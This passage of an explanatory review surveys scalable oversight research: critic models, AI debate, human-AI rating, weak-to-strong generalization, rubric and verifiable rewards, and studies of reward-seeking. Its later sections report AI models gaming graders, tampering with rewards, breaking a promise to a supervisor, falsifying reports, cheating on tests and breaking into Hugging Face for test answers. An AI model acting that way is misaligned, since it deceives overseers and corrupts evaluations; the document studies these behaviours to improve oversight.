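A labeler who accepts many critiques may be accepting false ones. The researchers tested for this by having people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The writers then checked whether other labelers had found the flaw.

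| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The help therefore let labelers find more real flaws without making their critiques noticeably less accurate, though they still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. They also criticized 78% of ordinary model-written summaries with help, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

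Larger models produced summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own work improved faster. The models could sometimes detect that an answer was bad without producing a critique that explained why, which doesn't help a labeler who relies on those critiques. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap between detecting and explaining flaws was closing as models grew.

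McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which ones had found the bug because they knew where it was. Training therefore rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that people who knew about the bug would rate highly.

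People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The reviewers were experienced contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught many more bugs planted in code than the reviewers did.

But CriticGPT reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and they made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

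False alarms can be harmful when serious bugs are rare. Suppose 10 programs in 100 have a serious bug, and a critic flags 8 of those along with 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 warnings are right, so a labeler who trusts them all will mark down more good programs than bad ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust their system to write longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

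The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique. Still, it suggests that unaided labelers had approved many faulty answers.

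Neither project trained a model on judgments people made with a critic's help. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

### Debate

A critic can be wrong, so a labeler may need help judging the critique too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and chooses a winner. Each model is rewarded only for winning, so it gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

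Suppose two models debate where someone should go on vacation, and one suggests Bali. The other objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the first answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler can't compare every destination, but can check how long an expedited passport takes. A debate between strong opponents follows only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but its outcome is evidence about how the others would have gone.

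A mathematical example shows how powerful debate could be in theory. One debater states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that number is prime.

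Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but that may take an enormous amount of time. A judge who simply checks a proposed answer, without a debate, can settle questions in NP, whose correct answers come with evidence that is quick to check. The original theory allowed the honest debater an exponential amount of computation, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest debater can win with far less computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many steps.

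### Debating a cherry-picked citation

Debate is a natural way to address selective quotation because a second model has a reason to look for what the first left out. For the supplement that improved memory in one study but not in nine others, the first model might say it works and quote only the positive study. The second could then quote a review that covers all ten. If the first replied that the negative studies used smaller doses, the second could quote the doses. The labeler would only have to decide whether the doses were the same, without searching the literature.

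If labelers judge such exchanges well, a model that expects this reply does better by describing the evidence as mostly negative from the start. For this to work, the second model must be able to find the missing studies, and neither side can be allowed to invent text. GopherCite's method for forcing exact quotations would help prevent this. The labeler must also give nine studies more weight than one. Otherwise a debater could use one poor negative study to attack a well-supported claim.

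Debate is less useful when no one has written down the truth. For example, an opponent may find nothing to quote against the claim that Red Bull gives you wings and would have to rely on the labeler's common sense.

### How well people judge debates

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and other early experiments, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Debate can help a great deal then, because debaters reveal parts of the hidden text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from better judgment.

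In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people as judges, 34 who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were skeptical of those views. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim. In others, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

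Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while their accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views reached 71% with debate and 56% with the single adviser. For skeptics, the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the single adviser argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. This adviser argued for the wrong side in about half of all sessions, so it is a worse source of advice than an assistant that usually tells the truth. The 7-point improvement over judges' own first answers is therefore a better measure of how much debate helped than the gap between the two methods.

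Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that style can also sway people judging a debate. They had 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for longer arguments. The rhetoric shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Speaking order seemed to matter more. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

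The researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. They also told the debaters to use rhetoric, and didn't test whether models would learn to do so through training. Because no one in the study judged the stories without a debate, the results can't show that debate is worse than the alternatives. But training that rewards models for winning would favor tactics like these.

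A full debate may also be unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues used weaker AI models to judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. It is unclear whether the same conditions would apply to human judges.

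### Dividing the work between people and AI

People can judge only the answers that an AI rater is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. When its confidence was 62% or lower, they used people's ratings instead.

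| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people rating the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence rating the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 uncertain sentences they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Combining the two was therefore more accurate than using either alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

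They also tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work. When people saw only the search results and selected quotations, they did better on sentences the AI had rated correctly and no worse on the others. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Showing people a short debate between two opposing AI arguments had little effect.

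As people gained experience, showing them evidence stopped improving their ratings of the uncertain sentences. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on average, up from 75.1% in the first round. In that later round, showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse. Combining the AI with the practiced, unaided raters gave 90.3% accuracy. People from the earlier rounds could also take part in the test with evidence, so practice may explain part of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%.

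*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, had much less encouraging results. It tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on reading, factual questions, expert knowledge and spotting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best combination of the two was right 69.3% of the time, a gain over the AI alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

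People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence identified them no better than chance. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People mostly adopted correct suggestions and rarely caught mistakes.

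Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller ones and send people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but did not improve deception detection. For example, if a suspicious conversation mentioned gardening, the AI might produce questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the speaker was deceptive. Leike and colleagues had anticipated that dividing up a judgment can leave out the part that matters. The participants were not experts, and a stronger model or better-trained raters could give different results.

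*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more positive results for court rulings that a person can win when the other side doesn't respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than the reviewers or the assistant alone. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most, and its advice helped more than it hurt overall.

Most of this work is still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

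### Learning the right lesson from flawed labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn the right behavior from labels that contain mistakes, rather than trying to improve people's labels. They used a small model in place of the human labeler. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels, then compared it with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

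A useful measure is how much of the gap between the two models the training closes:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches with correct labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a larger model that reaches 75% using the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap.

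Elasky and colleagues cite the work as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities. The larger models in that work usually outperformed their supervisors, but simple training left them well short of their full ability. They closed especially little of the gap between their supervisors' performance and their own full ability when trained as reward models for ChatGPT's answers.

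Whether a strong model can answer correctly despite bad labels should depend on the kind of mistakes they contain. Suppose labelers know that the Moon has gravity but sometimes click the wrong answer by accident. These mistakes follow no pattern, so a model that has already learned the physics can fit most of the labels by predicting the correct answers. But if most labelers believe that the Moon has no gravity, predicting their beliefs fits the labels better than predicting the truth, and a more capable model may just learn their mistake more precisely.

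The experiments could measure this because the researchers had the correct labels. For a task that no one can judge reliably, developers would have no ceiling to compare with, and they could not tell from high agreement with the labelers whether the model had learned the truth or the labelers' errors.

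## Replacing human comparisons with automatic checks

When developers already know the right answer to a question, a program can replace the labeler by comparing the model's answer with the known one. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which researchers call a verifiable reward. For tasks with no single right answer, developers increasingly have another AI model grade the response against a list of criteria or written principles. People still choose the answers, criteria and principles, but they do most of this before training starts instead of judging responses one at a time.

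### Matching a known answer

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and two match the known answer, for an average reward of 0.25. GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, gives each right attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more probable. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model sometimes gets right.

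A confident tone or a compliment to the user can't raise this reward. But the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A strict match can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently, so someone has to decide which variations to accept.

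The larger limitation is that most requests, like most of those from InstructGPT's customers, have no short, fixed answer.

### Search agents trained on short answers

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations before it could use its browser. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that such data is hard to collect at scale, and that newer models have learned to search from rewards for the final outcome alone. *ReSearch* (2025) describes one such model, trained with GRPO without examples of reasoning to imitate.

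*Search-R1* (2025) extends the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, by adding a search engine. The model starts reasoning about a question in writing. When it produces a query between two special markers, a program runs the search and inserts the retrieved passages into the text. The model can then search again or give its answer *a*, which the program compares with the known answer *a*\*:

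$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PPO or GRPO updates the model using this reward and a KL penalty. As in WebGPT's training, the model is trained only on the text it wrote, not on the retrieved passages.

| | WebGPT | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learned to search | By imitating 6,209 human demonstrations | By trial and error |
| Source of the reward | A reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons | A match with a known answer |
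| Where it searched | The live web, through Bing | A fixed copy of Wikipedia |
| What it produced | A paragraph with quoted references | A short answer without references |

Search-R1 was more accurate than systems that retrieve documents without this training. Across seven sets of questions, the average relative gain was 41% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20% for one with 3 billion. A relative gain of 41% would raise accuracy from 30% to about 42%, for example. The systems compared used the same search tool, training data and pretrained models, so the gain probably came from learning when and what to search for.

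The experiments don't show whether such a model could explain why people consider certain words bad, as WebGPT tried to do. The reward also doesn't depend on the sources. A model can find the right date on an unreliable page, or ignore the page and answer from memory, and still receive the full reward.

Commercial deep research agents have to write long reports as well as find facts. OpenAI trained the deep research agent it launched in February 2025 on both kinds of task, according to the agent's system card. Some tasks had known answers, while more open-ended ones came with rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A reasoning model graded the responses to both.

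### Rubrics for long reports

With a rubric, a grading model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *g*ₖ is 1 when the grader thinks the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a simple reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Take the accurate explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old (answer A) and the false one about floating astronauts (answer B). Suppose a teacher writes these criteria:

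| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that astronauts went to the Moon | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses words a six-year-old knows | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes a vivid comparison | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that the astronauts came home | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both answers score 0.8. The teacher never thought to penalize false claims about gravity, so the reward doesn't penalize B's error. If she adds "contains no factual errors" with a weight of 5, A's score rises to 0.87, and B's falls to 0.53 if the grading model recognizes the error. A grader that also treats the Moon as having no gravity would give both answers 0.87. The policy and the grader are often trained on similar text, and may start from the same pretrained model, so they can easily share a mistake.

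*DR Tulu* (2025) describes an open research agent whose rubrics change during training. A model compares the policy's current reports and proposes new criteria based on their differences, including some that penalize unwanted behavior. This resembles collecting fresh comparisons in RLHF, because the reward can respond to a new fault as it spreads. The agent's instructions require it to support every nontrivial claim with retrieved evidence, mark the exact words a source supports, and identify the passage by number. A program can confirm that the passage exists, but a reader or a grading model must judge whether it supports the claim.

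The trained model, which has 8 billion parameters, matched or beat several commercial agents on four benchmarks for long reports. That is a strong result for a small open model, but the benchmarks also rely on AI graders. Higher scores can show that the reports meet more criteria, but the reports may still have faults that the rubrics and graders miss.

*SciLENS* (2026) trains a later agent for scientific research and takes a steady rise in its rubric-based reward as evidence of better research. Over 1,200 training steps, the reward climbed quickly and then leveled off near 80. The average number of tool calls per task started at about 48, dipped, rose as the agent explored more, and then fell again. These curves show that training was stable, but they can't show that the reports became more reliable, because the reward also rises when a policy is overoptimized.

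### Judging by written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper of December 2022 replaced one kind of human comparison with a model's judgments. Its researchers wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests without being evasive, and they wrote a short list of principles to guide it.

In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticized its own answers according to a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and a feedback model estimated the probability that each was better according to one of the principles. These probabilities replaced human labels. If the feedback model gives answer A a probability *p* of being better, the reward model's loss is

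$$-p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A equals *p*. For *p* = 0.8, A should therefore score log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher than B, whereas a human choice would record only that A won.

People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, while the model supplied about 183,000 for harmlessness. The method also didn't prevent overoptimization. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and added stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

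In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, says the constitution's principles came from sources that included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The lecture describes the document as something used to produce training data, not as a statement of how the finished model behaves. Anthropic later added training for character traits such as curiosity, and researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behavior. The principles therefore reduced the number of human labels, but people still had to look at the results.

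Later training can also weaken what a model has learned from its principles. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models given character training to prefer cheese and American options. After further reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, the models still chose cheese at least 90% of the time. Their preference for American options ended between 18.8% and 89%, and no higher than 52.3% when the reward came from a constitution. These preferences are artificial, but the experiment shows that two traits from the same training can differ greatly in how long they last.

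A model can also learn to exploit the model that grades it. Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, describes a small experiment in which a model with 2 billion parameters rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and those ratings served as the reward. Across 60 runs, the same starting model developed very different habits. In one run it began describing its own answers as complete, well structured and worthy of full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the model had no criteria for its ratings. Serious rubrics are harder to exploit, but *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which used four games with built-in loopholes, found that models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. In one game the model could tamper with its reward, and in another it evaluated itself.

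### Learning to please the grader

A model can learn a specific trick, such as skipping a difficult test. It could also learn the general habit of working out what the grader checks and aiming for that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intended.

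Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They describe this work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the longer *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training.

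The researchers couldn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognize such statements as a test. Instead, they fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader preferred a certain style of code and the developers preferred the opposite. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If *f* is the coding style, *G* the grader and *D* the developers, the measure is

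$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If a model uses the style 90% of the time when the grader prefers it and 30% of the time when the developers do, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users liked the same style.

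Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions from the run sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the developers, users or an invented European law. When two of the other three conflicted and the grader wasn't involved, the gap between them changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

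The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
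| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion hardly changed its behavior, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal. A test in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports produced a similar pattern.

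The method also passed some checks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to cheat, and both sided with the grader more than the original models did. On one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. But the researchers also trained a model to favor users, and the method measured a slight lean toward the grader on three of four tests. They think this model had not learned its new preference well. The increase during o3's training was also smaller or uncertain on some tests, and none of the versions was the o3 that OpenAI released.

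In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, but didn't find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result. The result does show that training on automatic checks doesn't always increase measurable reward-seeking.

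The habit may also appear mainly where a model expects grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It readily cheated on tests, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot as reliably as the ordinary model did. When the researchers added a visible grader and told it they would grade its response, they could get it to misbehave on such requests too. This is less alarming than a general loss of good behavior, but an evaluation without a visible grader could miss the problem.

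Christiano (2026) warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the published version of his November lectures.

### How training spreads a habit

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even if the reward doesn't mention it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let *z* be 1 for answers that show some trait and 0 for the rest. Suppose a round of training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor *w*, which averages 1 over all the answers. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

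$$E[wz] - E[z] = E[wz] - E[w]E[z] = \text{Cov}(w,z)$$

A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to gain probability, whether or not it causes their success. In a simple simulation with GRPO, a trait that had no effect on the reward spread when the researchers made it more common among high-quality actions and declined when they made it less common there. A trait that appeared in none of the model's possible actions could not spread.

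Suppose a model considers what the grader will check in 10% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. If training multiplies the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward, the share of attempts that consider the grader rises to 14% after one round. The odds of such an attempt grow by half each round, so the share passes 50% after six rounds and 90% after eleven.

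*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A trick that works in only one of 100 environments gets little reinforcement, while paying attention to the grader can help in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

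Developers usually add variety to training to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. If the prediction holds, that variety could encourage a broader habit of trying to satisfy the grader. But doing the task as intended works across environments too, so the framework also allows that strategy to spread. Which one spreads should depend on how often each appears at the start and how much reward each earns, so a grader with fewer flaws gives reward-seeking less of an advantage.

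### Who checks the check

For some tasks, automatic rewards solve the problem of weak human evaluators. When the answer to a math problem is known, a labeler's limited time or taste for confident prose no longer affects the score. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding true correctness did much less to make wrong answers convincing.

For research reports and advice, whoever writes the automatic check takes on the oversight problem. This can be an improvement, because specialists can spend weeks on a rubric that a grader then uses thousands of times, whereas a labeler may have ten minutes for a comparison. The specialists can also publish the rubric, invite criticism and correct it. But a mistake in a rubric affects every answer graded with it, rather than a single comparison. A fixed rubric also has no place to record an unexpected fault that a labeler might notice.

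Models still need supervision when the answers are known. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. A program that compares answers would give a stolen answer full marks, so developers also have to monitor how a model gets its answers.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce such cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that tested agents in 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated 10% of the time or more. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that meets 100 such opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

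Good behavior may also spread beyond the tasks that developers grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and its health results improved even when the training included no health or science data. If this generalization is reliable, developers won't need a separate check for every situation. However, a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on those benchmarks, so developers can't tell from the scores alone why the model behaved better.

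Developers can test an automatic check by having experts independently examine a sample of the answers it scored highest. This works if the experts can find the errors, but Huang and colleagues' specialists often missed them when working alone. Experts may therefore need help from critics or opposing arguments to audit an automatic grader too.
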